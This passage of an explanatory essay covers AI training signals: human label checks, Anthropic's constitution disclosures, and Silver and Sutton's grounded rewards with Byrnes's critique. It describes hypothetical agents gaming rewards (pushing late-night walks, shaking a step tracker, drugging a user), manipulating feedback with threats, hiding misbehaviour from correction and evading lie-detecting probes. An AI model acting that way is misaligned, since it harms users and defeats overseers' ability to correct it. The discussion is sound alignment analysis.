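People could test for this with pairs that separate the two meanings, such as a kind, accurate comment on a poem and a harsh, inaccurate one. A few dozen pairs would expose the mistake, provided somebody thought of harshness as a possible misreading. Wen and colleagues say a constitution would still need this kind of human check, and the test with political statements showed why a clear instruction is not enough. In another hybrid, people label only easy examples and rely on the model to extend the concept to harder ones.

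### What Anthropic discloses about its mix

Anthropic's published account of its 2026 constitution describes a similar division of work, with people writing the principles and Claude models writing and ranking answers. It does not give the share of rankings that people produce or check.

The company still used human labels in its work on the Claude 4 generation. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with human labels they call "production-grade", and they write that leading developers typically put a huge amount of human effort into labelling. Outsiders cannot tell from this term who the annotators were, what instructions they followed or how much their labels influenced a released model. So when a Claude model declines to flatter someone, they cannot tell how much that comes from the constitution and how much from annotators.

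### Rewards from experience, corrected by people

All these methods score an answer before anyone knows its consequences. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that human raters undervalue. It proposes grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, a cake recipe could be scored by someone who has eaten the cake rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe.

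Grounded rewards are a third kind of signal, based on the consequences of following an answer. They could expose errors that preference labels or self-generated signals miss, because people sometimes approve a persuasive wrong answer, and a copy of the policy used as a judge may share the policy's mistake.

A single measurement such as heart rate is too narrow a goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent learns from a reward that combines several measurements. At the upper level, user feedback adjusts that combination.

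Suppose a fitness agent earns 0.5 points for every thousand steps its user takes and 1 point for every hour of sleep. It earns 11.5 points on a day when the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps 7.5 hours. If the agent talks the user into late-night walks, steps rise to 14,000, sleep falls to 6 hours and the reward rises to 13. The user complains once of exhaustion, and the upper level raises the reward for sleep to 3 points an hour, which changes what the agent learns from every later day of data. The old routine now earns 26.5 points and the late walks 25, so the agent gets more reward by dropping the walks.

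Silver and Sutton argue that such a system could notice people's distress and correct a bad reward before it did serious harm. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and most of its examples come from areas such as fitness, language learning and science, where sensors or exams can measure outcomes. Honesty is harder to measure this way, because a user who never discovers a lie may report being satisfied.

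Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that adjustable rewards do not solve reward gaming. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. If every available combination of measurements rewards something harmful when an agent pursues it hard enough, a better way of choosing between combinations doesn't help. User feedback has the same problem, because an agent could improve it through threats or manipulation.

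Byrnes accepts that trial and error works on today's agents. Developers see bad behaviour, switch the agent off, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it could then hide the bad behaviour. Giving the agent short-term goals would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

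The disagreement is partly about when feedback shapes an agent's goals. If this happens while the agent is still too weak to manipulate anyone, it might learn not to try. Byrnes doubts this because, as he explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025), a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for being caught lying. Undetected lies still earn reward, so the agent may learn to lie carefully. The experiments in which trained models misled human evaluators show a mild version of this problem, but nobody has tested either side's claims on agents as capable as the ones they describe.

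Byrnes directs his objection at future agents that learn mainly through reinforcement learning. He thinks the kindness of current language models is some evidence of good motives, because these models get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. In his view, the danger grows as models get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes responded there. The original proposal also has a partial answer, that people already revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming them. That works if the revision comes in time and the agent cannot prevent it, which is what Byrnes disputes. Byrnes also quotes Silver saying in a podcast that he does not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

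Byrnes has no finished alternative, but he is looking for rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts as well as its visible behaviour, which is how he believes human social instincts work. Probes on a model's activations are a simple version of this idea. They could in principle penalise a lie that no user would discover, but only if the policy does not learn to evade the probe during training, as it did in some of the lie-detector experiments.
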